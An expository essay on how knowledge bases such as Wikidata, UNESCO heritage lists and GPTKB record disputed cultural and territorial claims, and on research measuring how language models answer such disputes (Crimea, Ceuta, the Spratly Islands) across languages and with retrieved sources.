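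The objection is also practical, because a category can change the lives of the people put in it. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines race classification in South Africa under apartheid. Officials assigned each person to a racial group, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Members of one family were sometimes put in different groups. Bowker and Star use "torque" for the way such a system twists the life of someone who doesn't fit it. Disputes over gender categories in open knowledge bases involve a milder form of the same problem.

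A cultural knowledge base has far less force than a race law, but it can still make a category look more natural than it is. Desmet and colleagues faced this problem when they coded ethnicity. The survey's ethnic question classed 99.5% of Zambian respondents as Black, though they spoke 18 languages between them. In Venezuela everyone reported speaking Spanish, so race distinguished groups but language did not. The researchers used whichever variable best matched existing classifications, which meant language in Zambia and race in Venezuela. This was sensible, but if they had used race in Zambia or language in Venezuela, that country would have appeared to have almost no ethnic diversity.

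Researchers usually reply that a coarse category can be useful without fully describing a culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that comparing one region with a supposedly uniform West is sociologically problematic but still a practical way to show what models lack. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes proxies as "partial windows". Even AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as "one layer among many".

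Another argument for coarse categories is that they require fewer writers. Dividing Indonesia by its 38 provinces, two sexes and three generations gives 228 groups, and two writers for each would mean 456 people. Mahendra and colleagues needed only 22 and still couldn't find replacements when some didn't finish.

The reply seems right for an entry that works as a rough guide, such as JP-1, particularly if it records what share of people agree and the known exceptions. The reply is much weaker when an entry tells people what their own culture is, since a mistake then affects people who know better and may have had no part in writing the entry.

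### Whose soup is borscht?

Shared dishes are a good test of where one culture ends, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has handled several. Its heritage lists cover living practices, so the entries are for cooking borscht and making couscous, not for the foods themselves. States submit nominations, and the decision is made by a committee of 24 states elected from those that have joined UNESCO's heritage convention.

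Ukraine added borscht cooking to its national heritage list in 2020, Travel Tomorrow reports, and nominated it to UNESCO before Russia's full-scale invasion. UNESCO's committee was due to consider it in 2023 for the Representative List, the general list of living heritage. After the invasion, Ukraine asked for a faster decision on grounds of extreme urgency, according to La Prensa Latina's *Ukrainian borscht soup inscribed to Unesco list of heritage*. On 1 July 2022 the committee instead put the "Culture of Ukrainian borscht cooking" on the list of heritage in need of urgent safeguarding. The war had displaced people who cooked borscht together and grew the vegetables for it.

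The Times of Israel's *UNESCO recognizes Ukrainian borshch soup as endangered heritage* reports that Russia strongly opposed the listing. The soup is also widely eaten in Russia and Poland, and is common in Ashkenazi Jewish cooking. In a statement quoted by SBS, UNESCO said that the listing recognised the importance of borscht cooking among Ukrainians and "does not imply exclusivity, nor ownership". Ukraine's culture minister nevertheless announced victory in "the war for borsch", Michigan Public (2022) reported. Ukraine's Ministry of Culture and Information Policy went further, publishing a statement that borscht "should be associated exclusively with Ukraine".

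The difference between the two positions is easy to miss when they are written as triples. "Borscht cooking – is part of the heritage of – Ukraine" leaves room for a similar triple about Poland, but "Borscht – belongs to – Ukraine" excludes one if the ontology allows only one owner. An editor who cited the UNESCO listing for the second version would be attributing to UNESCO a claim it expressly denied.

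The couscous listing put several countries in a single entry. Algeria had angered Morocco in 2016 by planning to nominate the dish alone, according to Africanews' *North Africa's iconic dish couscous gets UNESCO recognition* (2020). The two rivals then joined Tunisia and Mauritania in a shared bid, which succeeded in December 2020. The listing covers the "knowledge, know-how and practices" of producing and eating couscous, and doesn't say which country makes the original or the best. (A Moroccan restaurant manager told reporters, with all due respect to the others, that it was Morocco.)

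Both cases went through states. DW's *Couscous joins intangible heritage list* (2020) calls couscous a Berber dish, but Berbers live in several countries and have no state of their own to nominate it. So a UNESCO listing is good evidence that governments recognise a practice as part of their countries' heritage, but weaker evidence about which people within or across those countries keep it. The lack of a listing isn't evidence against a group's claim.

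### A test set sorted by UNESCO's categories

*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses a different UNESCO scheme, the Framework for Cultural Statistics, to organise CulturaX, a collection of 1,500 English-language questions with reference answers. The framework sorts cultural activity into nine domains and 46 subdomains.

A small model sorted about 30,000 existing prompts into the UNESCO classes, and another wrote extra questions for classes that had few. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and a small Llama model filtered out any it did not rate as helpful, harmless and honest. Three graduate researchers checked the sorting on 100 questions, and they were right 84.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the model.

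Each item has three parts, $(q_i, r_i, c_i)$: the question, the reference answer and the class. The class comes from UNESCO's scheme and is a kind of activity, such as crafts or dance. No field records which group's crafts or dances they are. Two festival classes contain 771 of the 1,500 questions, while opera and musical instruments have only one each. A single question about opera can't show whether a model is as accurate about Chinese opera as about Italian opera.

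Kashyap and colleagues counted several kinds of cultural error, including treating a diverse culture as uniform. CulturePark, a model fine-tuned on cultural material, made at least one such error on 36.4% of questions and treated a diverse culture as uniform on 15.8%. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B made at least one error on 54.9%. With no group recorded, the evaluation had to infer from each question whose culture it concerned. The researchers acknowledge that their approach doesn't fully capture contested norms or diversity within cultures, and that automated scoring may miss local nuance.

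One of their examples is a question about whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings. The preferred answer is that practices vary across cultures and families, and that it is best to respect people's preferences. That is good advice when nobody has said who the family is. But a host who has explained that half the guests are observant Muslims from Aceh and the other half are Balinese Hindus needs an answer about those two groups, and CulturaX has no field that a developer could use to check whether a model can give one.

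## How can a database record that people disagree?

Each row of the small tipping table holds one value, so an editor adding the usual size of an American restaurant tip would have to choose between the tipping guides' figure and the lower one from Pew's survey. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base that Wikipedia draws on, can store both. Editors can enter each figure with its source, note who disputes it, and mark one as better supported.

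### How a Wikidata statement is built

A Wikidata statement starts as a triple. Wikidata calls the subject an item, the relation a property and the object a value. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write the whole statement as

$$(s, p, v)[q_1 : v_1, \dots, q_n : v_n].$$

Each pair $q_i : v_i$ is a qualifier, a note that limits the statement or gives its context. For example, the statement that Constantine of Preslav created the Cyrillic script has the qualifier "sourcing circumstances: hypothesis". A statement should also have at least one reference to a source, and it always has a rank.

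Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page defines three ranks. Normal is the default and implies no judgement. Preferred is for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus. Deprecated is for values known to be wrong, including old beliefs such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. A value that used to be true, such as a city's former mayor, keeps its normal rank and gets an end date.

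A database can hold two incompatible statements because it can record a claim without asserting it. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, gives the example of a painting, "Madonna with the Blue Diadem", whose record names Raphael as creator with normal rank and Gianfrancesco Penni with preferred rank. Wikidata stores each attribution as a separate object with its own qualifiers, references and rank. It adds a plain triple, "this painting – creator – Penni", only for the best-ranked attribution. So the database records that someone credited Raphael without asserting that Raphael painted it.

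If $P$ is the set of an item's preferred statements for some property and $N$ is the set of its normal ones, the best-ranked statements are

$$B = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \neq \varnothing,\\ N & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$B$ never includes deprecated statements. A "truthy" query returns only the values of the statements in $B$. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow searching in GraphQL by best rank*, a 2026 page from the developers' task tracker, notes that this leaves out qualifiers and references.

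Under what logicians call the open-world assumption, a missing statement means only that nobody has entered one, so an editor has to record an absence explicitly. Di Pasquale and colleagues quote two of Wikidata's own examples. Elizabeth I has "no value" for children, meaning that she had none, while Shakespeare has an "unknown value" for date of birth, meaning that there was a date but no record of it survives. Editors sometimes confuse the two, as when one gave an anonymous eighteenth-century work "no value" for author, as if nobody had written it. A developer who treats every statement without a "disputed" note as undisputed makes a similar mistake, because a dispute may exist that nobody has entered.

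### Which country is Crimea in?

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine and much of the international community reject the annexation. Wikidata's *country (P17)* page defines the property as the sovereign state that an item is in, so anyone filling it in has to take a position on sovereignty. Under Wikidata's guidance, editors can enter all the values when sources disagree about something that should have only one, and use qualifiers to tell them apart. The table shows how an editor could do this for Crimea within the rules, but it is not a copy of the live item, which editors can change at any time.

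| Part of the statement | First country statement | Second country statement |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Ukraine | Russia |
| Qualifier: nature of statement | de jure (in law) | de facto (in practice) |
| Qualifier: start time | 1991 | 2014 |
| Qualifier: statement disputed by | Russia | Ukraine |
| Reference | UN General Assembly Resolution 68/262 | annexation treaty of March 2014 |
| Rank | normal | normal |

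A simple truthy query for Crimea's country looks like this, where Q7835 is Crimea and P17 is "country":

`SELECT * { wd:Q7835 wdt:P17 ?value }`

For the record above, the simple query would return only "Ukraine" and "Russia". Those two names don't reveal a dispute, because the same query about Lake Geneva, which lies in two countries, would produce the same kind of answer. If an editor raised either country to preferred rank, the query would return only that country. The full record would still contain the other statement, but the user of the simple query wouldn't know.

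To see the dispute, a user has to ask for the full record:

`SELECT * { wd:Q7835 p:P17 ?st . ?st ps:P17 ?value ; wikibase:rank ?rank . OPTIONAL { ?st pq:P1310 ?disputedBy } }`

The qualifier P1310 means "statement disputed by". Without OPTIONAL, the query would skip any country statement that nobody had marked as disputed. So the user needs to know about the qualifier beforehand and write the query to allow for its absence.

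The full record isn't neutral either. Russian law treats Crimea as part of Russia, so labelling only Ukraine's claim "de jure" already favours Ukraine. The rules for outdated and mistaken values cause a similar problem. An editor who accepts the annexation would give the Ukrainian statement an end date of 2014, as something that used to be true, while an editor who rejects it might deprecate the Russian statement as never having been true. Editors are supposed to use ranks to record consensus rather than their own views, but *Agreeing and disagreeing in collaborative knowledge graph construction* found that more than half of controversial discussions on Wikidata don't reach consensus.

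Free text can record the same dispute in a less orderly way. The Wikimedia Commons page *Crimea* has a one-line description that calls the peninsula "disputed between Ukraine (de jure) and Russia (de facto)". The captions below it differ by language. The Russian one describes Crimea as part of the Russian Federation, the German one as an autonomous republic within Ukraine, and the Turkish one as the homeland of the Crimean Tatars. A person who reads all of them will notice the disagreement, but a program that fetches the caption in one language will get a single position and no sign of the others.

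### How often do editors record doubt?

In a 2024 study, Di Pasquale and colleagues counted how often editors use these tools for cultural heritage, in a sample of almost 3 million items and 34.6 million statements. They looked for claims with "weaker logical status", which editors record without simply asserting them as true. They compared statements outside the best rank, unknown values, and qualifiers such as "possibly" or "disputed".

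| | Films and recordings | Visual works | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,251,626 | 1,078,855 | 625,110 |
| Statements | 17,141,394 | 12,850,825 | 4,584,444 |
| Outside the best rank | 43,211 | 9,056 | 14,055 |
| – deprecated ones among these | 7,622 | 3,057 | 1,568 |
| Unknown value | 4,896 | 106,521 | 1,843 |
| Qualifier expressing doubt | 2,086 | 111,641 | 1,318 |
| – leaving out "circa" | 719 | 3,988 | 330 |
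| All three methods, share of statements | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Together, the three methods cover under 1% of the statements, and even that overstates how much disagreement editors record. Many of the statements outside the best rank are old follower counts or translated titles. Most of the qualifiers on visual works are "circa", which marks an approximate date. Excluding "circa", about one statement in 6,900 has a qualifier expressing doubt.

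A higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean more disputes. The researchers used 1.2 million stars for comparison, and 27% of the statements about them had weaker status, nearly all because of their rank. Many of these statements were brightness measurements.

A better comparison is with RKD, a specialist catalogue of Dutch and Flemish art that deliberately keeps discarded attributions, which make up 8.5% of its attributions. For European paintings of the 17th to 20th centuries that are in Wikidata but not in RKD, the figure was 0.13% (448 out of 340,661). The true gap may be a little smaller, because the researchers counted an attribution as discarded only if it was outside the best rank. Two rival attributions with normal rank would both have counted as current. But Wikidata would need tens of thousands of such cases to match RKD's rate, so editors are probably leaving out a lot of known disagreement.

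The researchers mainly blame the tools for being ambiguous and hard to use. Editors can express one idea as "hypothesis", "hypothetically" or "scientific hypothesis", and the researchers found 419 different values for "sourcing circumstances" alone. About half of the deprecated heritage statements had a stated reason, but fewer than 1% of the preferred ones did. The researchers propose requiring editors to give reasons and adding a five- or seven-step scale of certainty. This would make doubt easier to search for, but editors would still have to agree on where a claim belongs on the scale.

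Di Pasquale and colleagues didn't count "statement disputed by", the qualifier made for recording disagreement. *Controversies in Wikidata*, a short talk by a Wikimedia Foundation researcher (Diego (WMF), 2022), found that editors have an established practice of using it for well-known controversies, but only with certain properties. The talk also looked at discussion pages and at reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, and found that more popular items attract more controversy. An entry about a village's funeral custom may therefore have no dispute marked only because few people who know the custom have seen the entry.

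### What survives on the way to a model

Editors do use qualifiers for other purposes. Falquet and Aljalbout found them on about 20% of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements at the start of 2025. Many only add detail, such as which character an actor played, and a developer can drop these without making the statement false. Others limit where or when a statement holds, or express uncertainty. For example, software that drops "hypothesis" from the statement about the Cyrillic script presents a guess as fact.

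Sorting qualifiers automatically isn't always easy. The qualifier "country" sometimes limits a statement to one country and sometimes just repeats where a town is. Falquet and Aljalbout estimate that less than 10% of qualifier uses limit a statement's context, so someone who quickly checks a random sample could easily conclude that dropping qualifiers is harmless.

Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) announced the Wikidata Embedding Project, which makes Wikidata searchable by meaning for developers of AI systems. Wikidata's Vector Database page documents the conversion. Software first writes each item out as text, with its name, description, aliases and statements, and puts qualifiers in brackets after the values. In that format, the illustrative record for Crimea would include a line roughly like this:

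> country: Ukraine (nature of statement: de jure, start time: 1991, statement disputed by: Russia), Russia (nature of statement: de facto, start time: 2014, statement disputed by: Ukraine)

This keeps the dispute, but the documentation doesn't list ranks or references among the parts of an item that go into the text. The UN resolution and the treaty would be gone, and a reader couldn't tell whether editors preferred one country. The documentation also doesn't explain whether the software removes deprecated statements first. If the software keeps them, a value that editors rejected could look the same as one they accepted.

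| Form | Values | Qualifiers | References | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | all | yes | yes | yes |
| Text for the vector database | yes | in brackets | not listed | not listed |
| Truthy result | best-ranked only | no | no | no |

The software then splits long items into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector. Each chunk repeats the item's name and description but includes only some of its statements. If Crimea's description is like the one on Commons, every chunk will mention the dispute, but the qualifiers will appear only in the chunk with the country statements. A good one-line description may therefore preserve a dispute better than a carefully qualified statement.

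Nobody can read a qualifier back out of the vector, but the full record still contains it. The search returns item numbers and similarity scores, so the developer has to fetch the content separately anyway. The vectors also come from a September 2024 copy of Wikidata, and the documentation describes search results as starting points, not answers. According to Heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators recommend using the vectors to find the right record and then reading the structured data. A developer who fetches only the truthy values instead of the full record loses the qualifiers and puts "Ukraine, Russia" in the prompt.

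The text in a model's prompt can change its answer. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o mini's answers shifted from favouring Russia's claim to Crimea to favouring Ukraine's when the model was given retrieved documents, which mostly supported Ukraine's claim.

### Crimea in a graph taken from a model

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, built a general knowledge graph entirely from a language model's answers. It has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. GPTKB's *Crimea* page lists 84 statements and shows no ranks or outside references. The model put the dispute into the names of the relations instead:

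| Relation | Object |
|---|---|
| administeredDeFactoBy | Russian Federation |
| recognizedByMostStatesAsPartOf | Ukraine |
| claimedBy | Russian Federation; Ukraine |
| statusDisputedBy | Ukraine; most United Nations member states |

The advantage over qualifiers is that "Crimea – recognizedByMostStatesAsPartOf – Ukraine" still makes sense as a plain triple, so the crucial part remains when software strips everything else. It also avoids Wikidata's problem of one property that presumes a sovereign. But "statusDisputedBy" doesn't specify which status is in dispute. Russia isn't on the list, which only makes sense if the status is the one Russia claims. Wikidata makes this clear by attaching the dispute to a particular statement.

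Naming relations so specifically produces 207,633 of them, which can make facts harder to find. A user who asks for the country of Livadia, a town in Crimea, might miss Russia because the graph stores it under "deFactoCountry". Merging similar relations makes facts easier to find but can remove important distinctions. For example, GPTKB's "contestedBy" relation includes statements that the model originally generated with the relation "previouslyContestedBy".

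Merging places causes similar trouble. The page on Crimea shows that the software linked both "Crimean Republic (as claimed by Russia)" and "Autonomous Republic of Crimea (as claimed by Ukraine)" to the same entry. A user can still see the original wording, but a query that follows the links returns only one place. Versions that appear to be earlier had the opposite fault and split the place into several entries, including GPTKB's *Crimea (by Russian authorities after 2014)*, which misclassifies the peninsula as a farmer.

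GPTKB also uses "provenance" in an unusual sense. Its *Triple T98465* records that Livadia's de facto country is Russia and shows the steps in which models classified and matched the names. Users can see why the software linked a name to a particular entry, but not who holds that Russia governs Livadia or where to check that claim.

Human judges checked a sample of 200 triples on the web and rated 94.5% of them as true. They could also choose "plausible", "implausible" or "false", but not "disputed", so a high score doesn't show that the graph handles disputes well. Context mattered in a separate test with an automated judge, where the share of triples rated as true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when they were judged without the description of their subject.

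### Should a database record every view?

Recording both sides can create false balance. If Ukraine and Russia both have normal rank, their claims look equally well supported, although far more states accept Ukraine's. Giving Ukraine preferred rank corrects this in the full record but removes Russia from truthy results. The simple query therefore can't return both claims and show that one has much more support. Wikidata's Vector Database page presents storing each statement only once, however often people repeat it elsewhere, as a strength. This helps little-known facts, but it can also make a fringe claim look as common as a widely held one.

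A database could record disagreement by listing who accepts each claim, but the lists soon become unmanageable. Contributors to OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, considered tags naming the countries that support each claimant in a boundary dispute. One contributor calculated in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal talk:Mapping disputed boundaries/Possible extensions* that a single dispute could need three tags with up to 200 values each. Even a shorter list takes up space in a prompt, and retrieving more entries has often failed to improve models' answers.

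Someone also has to decide which disputants count. In the mailing-list discussion *DWG policy on Crimea*, one contributor wanted in principle to record all claims, but noted that small groups and even individuals claim territories with almost no chance of recognition. The contributor suggested excluding these "trolls" while still recording who controls a territory. Chance of recognition is a practical test, but it favours those who already have power. GPTKB lists the Crimean Tatars as Crimea's indigenous people but doesn't mention them among those who dispute its status. A rule that counted only states would leave them out by design. UNESCO's process similarly gives Berbers no way to nominate couscous themselves.

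In the same discussion, Hormann (2018), in *DWG policy on Crimea*, rejected the idea of recording each country's view of the borders. Hormann argued that OpenStreetMap should hold one consistent model of what people can observe, and that users who want more should get it elsewhere. Even political factions within a country can disagree about how far it extends. (At the time, OpenStreetMap included Crimea in both countries and marked it as disputed.)

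Hormann's argument is strong for a map, since a visitor can see who controls a border post. It works less well for norms, because those entries describe what people believe and expect, and a survey can often measure disagreement about that. The apparent conflict over the American tip mostly disappears if the database has one relation for what diners say they leave and another for what guides recommend. Separating control from sovereignty also resolves part of the Crimean dispute, although both countries still claim sovereignty.

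JP-3, the entry that describes a tip in Japan as possibly rude, is harder to record properly. An editor could add the qualifier "disputed by", but would have to name who disputes the statement, and the statement would still need a reference. The entry's only source is text from GPT-3.5, so the editor would first have to find out whether anyone in Japan holds that view.

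## What do models do when their sources conflict?

Recording both sides of a dispute only helps if the model uses them sensibly. Most experiments on this involve territorial disputes, probably because rival claims to land are well documented and mutually exclusive.

### The same question in different languages

A model can contradict itself even when it is given no sources. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) turned 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list into multiple-choice questions, such as whether Ceuta belongs to Spain or Morocco. They asked each question in English and in the main language of each claimant, 49 languages in total. In their example, a model answers "Spain" when asked in Spanish or English but "Morocco" when asked in Arabic.

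Their dataset, BorderLines, comes with three measures that later studies reused. Factuality is the share of English answers that name the country Wikipedia lists as being in control. Consistency is the share of pairs of answers about a territory that agree. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the countries a model names in $n$ languages, then

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}[c_i = c_j],$$

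where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For Ceuta, only the Spanish and English answers match, so one pair in three agrees and the score is 33.3.

The third measure, geopolitical bias, compares two rates of agreement with Wikipedia. "Con" is the rate when the question is in the controlling country's language, and "Non" is the rate in the other claimants' languages:

$$\text{Bias} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Con} - \text{Non}}{\text{Non}}.$$

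For GPT-4, the two rates were 76.9% and 63.2%, which gives a bias of 21.6. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut the bias to 10.2, while telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to 33.8. The peacekeeper prompt didn't always help. It made GPT-4 answer "Ukraine" for Crimea in both Russian and Ukrainian. But for the Golan Heights, GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, and with the prompt it answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic.

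None of these measures rewards a model for explaining a dispute. The factuality measure also favours whoever controls the land. Israel controls the Golan Heights, so the answer "Israel" presumably counts as correct, although the territory is internationally recognised as Syrian.

### Sources in one language or several

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* added sources to this test. The resulting dataset, BordIRlines, pairs 720 of the questions with 7,436 passages from 905 Wikipedia articles in the same 49 languages. Each prompt included the ten closest paragraphs from articles on the territory and its claimants.

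The researchers varied the languages the software could search. With passages only in the asker's language, GPT-4o mini's consistency fell from 78.6 to 71.7 and GPT-4o's from 79.9 to 77.2. Command-R, an open model whose developer trained it to use retrieved text, improved from 64.2 to 74.3. When the software could search English and all the claimants' languages, Command-R improved further, to 78.7. (The appendix gives somewhat different figures. In it, GPT-4o mini scores 77.9 with several languages, so it gained nothing over having no sources at all.)

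Retrieval also raised factuality and reduced bias in all four main models. Command-R's bias fell from 28.7 without sources to 12.2 with passages in the asker's language and 5.9 with passages in several languages. The clearest evidence that the passages themselves caused such changes comes from a test that supplied passages in a different language from the question. In that test, Llama 3 8B's bias became −9.0, meaning it agreed with Wikipedia more often when the question was not in the controlling country's language.

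A developer who lets a model search in several languages may still not get a mixture of them. When the question was in English, about 94% of the retrieved passages were in English too. Consistency can also improve for a bad reason, which is that everyone gets passages from the same source. According to the appendix, GPT-4o's consistency was highest, at 90.1, when all the passages came from English Wikipedia. A developer could get a similar result by giving all users one government's account.

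The prompt told the models to choose one claimant and forbade answers such as "all" or "none". The test therefore shows which side a model takes when it has to choose, but not whether it would have described the disagreement if allowed to.

### Taking a side from neutral text

Six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Without sources, GPT-4o answered that the islands belong to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and to the People's Republic of China when asked in Chinese. Adding passages from English Wikipedia changed its answers to the Chinese questions to "Vietnam", even though most of the passages the software retrieved were neutral or irrelevant.

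The researchers then asked GPT-4o to cite its sources and explain its choice. One neutral English passage came up for questions in every language. When asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o answered that the documents showed Vietnam's claim to be well established and recognised in Vietnam's legal framework. When asked in Chinese, it chose China and pointed to China's administration of the islands as part of Hainan province. Both explanations cited sources, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that the choice depended on the language of the question.

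Something similar happened with the Yalu River, on the border between China and North Korea. GPT-4o mini switched its answer from China to North Korea on the English questions once it had passages to read, although all the relevant passages were neutral. GPT-4o kept its answer. So neutral wording in a database entry doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, at least when the model has to choose one country.

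### Sources that take sides

Wikipedia's editions have different authors but share a policy of neutrality. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) repeated the BorderLines test with sources that have much more to disagree about. They collected 118 million articles from state media, meaning outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence.

For all four models, pooling the state media of all the claimants gave more consistent and less biased answers than using only the media of the country whose language the question was in. But pooling also gave the lowest factuality. Overall, state media lowered factuality in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, whereas Wikipedia passages raised it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia has an advantage here because the answer key also comes from Wikipedia.

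The worst results came from English articles published by a country's state media, apparently for foreigners. When the software supplied only these articles, bias exceeded 100 for Llama and Command-R. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the English articles were more partisan or the models were more easily swayed in English. The problem could be serious for languages with little other text online. State media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one large web collection, so a search in Uyghur may return one government's view without anyone intending it.

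Asking a model to weigh its sources can make its answers more consistent. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick out the relevant points, discuss each passage and combine the arguments from a neutral perspective before answering. Across three languages, its agreement with the country in control of each territory rose from 81.6% with ordinary retrieval to 100%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 territories. Always naming the country in control also makes answers consistent, but not necessarily balanced.

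All these models are now old. Even the 2026 study of state media used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Newer models still answer differently in different languages when they are given no sources. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that three models agreed with the same geopolitical statements to different degrees depending on the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and only GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both Chinese and English. The scoring favors Taiwan's position, so it measures agreement with that position as well as consistency.

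*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that models' answers to factual questions varied mainly with the language of the question, while their answers about disputes depended more on the model's home country, especially if that country was involved.

### Why do the sources disagree?

A territorial dispute is only one kind of conflict. In the earlier wedding example, the software might retrieve one entry saying that guests give money and another saying that they give household goods. The right answer depends on whether one entry is out of date, customs differ by region, or people in the same town disagree about what is proper.

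*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types, one of which is "no conflict". Its dataset has 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators classified each question's results and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the decision. The table applies these types to the invented wedding example.

| Type | Questions | How it could arise for wedding gifts | What the model should do |
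|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | One entry says "money", the other "cash in an envelope" | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | One entry describes the North, the other the South | Combine the two without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | People in the same town disagree about whether money is polite | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
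| Outdated information | 62 | Guests used to give household goods and now give money | Give the current custom, and perhaps mention the old one |
| Misinformation | 5 | One entry is simply wrong | Ignore it and rely on the sound source |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the sources. A person could accept that Northerners give money and Southerners give household goods, but not that money is both the polite gift and an insult at the same wedding.

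Mistaking one type of conflict for another can do harm. If the model treats a regional difference as a debate, it may tell a guest in the South that opinions vary when everyone at the wedding expects household goods. If it treats a live dispute as outdated information, it may take the younger generation's side by presenting the older generation's view as obsolete. The entries "guests give money" and "guests give household goods" could be worded the same way in all these cases, so a date, a place or a note of who disputes the entry would help to tell them apart.

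### Does it help to name the conflict first?

Cattan and colleagues tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. With a plain prompt, 59–68% of answers handled the conflict in the way its type called for. The range was 68–77% when the models had to name the type before answering, and 88–91% when the researchers told them the correct type. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges on 89% of a sample of 100.

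The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, which did best with a plain prompt. The figures are percentages of answers that handled the conflict appropriately.

| Type | Plain prompt | Model names the type first | Model is told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
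| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Almost all the improvement from naming the type came in cases where opinions conflicted. With a plain prompt, Gemini usually gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. Naming the type made the results slightly worse when there was no conflict, perhaps because the question led the model to look for one.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this. On questions with a single correct answer, the models included that answer about 90% of the time, even with the plain prompt. Part of their trouble was that they identified the type of disagreement correctly in only 53–65% of cases. When told the type, they could usually write a suitable answer.

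This suggests a use for a cultural knowledge base, though the experiment didn't test it. An editor who knows that two wedding entries describe different regions could record that, so the model wouldn't have to guess. The test had only five examples of misinformation, too few to show much about how models handle it, and newer models may be better at diagnosing conflicts.

### How much conflicting evidence do answers ignore?

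Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure the problem claim by claim. A model splits an answer into short factual claims and compares each one with every source, which can support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. For claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the set of sources that support it and $D_i^-$ the set that contradict it. For an answer with $N$ claims, the two scores are

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\#\{i : |D_i^+| > 0 \text{ and } |D_i^-| > 0\}}{N}, \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}.$$

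CS-C is the share of claims that have sources on both sides. CS-R also accounts for how many sources are on each side. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose the software retrieves five sources about wedding gifts. Three report that guests in the North give money, and two report that guests in the South give household goods. Two of the five also mention an envelope. The answer "Guests give money. They put it in an envelope" contains two claims. Three sources support the first and two contradict it, so its ratio is 2/5. No source contradicts the second, so its ratio is 0. CS-C is therefore 1/2, and CS-R is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

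An answer scores better if it explains why the sources differ. If the first claim were replaced with "Northern guests give money and Southern guests give household goods", all five sources would support it, because a source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Both scores would then fall to 0.

Liu and colleagues gave three models sources that disagreed on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. They compared three prompts: a plain one, one that asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and one that gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. The table shows CS-C as a percentage.

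| Model | Plain prompt | Asked for balance | Detailed rules for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

By this measure, the models still ignored conflicting evidence for about half the claims, and asking for balance barely helped. The detailed rules worsened Qwen3-32B's score.

The measure probably exaggerates the problem, as the wedding example shows. Suppose the model writes, "Three guides say guests give money. Two say they give household goods. Cash goes in an envelope." This answer is fairly balanced, but if the scoring software treats each custom as a separate claim, the first has a ratio of 2/5 and the second 3/5. CS-C then rises to 2/3 and CS-R to 1/3, both worse than the scores for the answer that mentioned only money. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with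 the detailed rules, which required models to attribute their claims.

The scores also treat all sources as equally reliable, so an unreliable website can turn a well-established claim into a conflicted one. But the underlying labels seem fairly good. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether a claim had sources on both sides in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of its disagreements with the reference labels and found that 28 came from problems with the reference labels.

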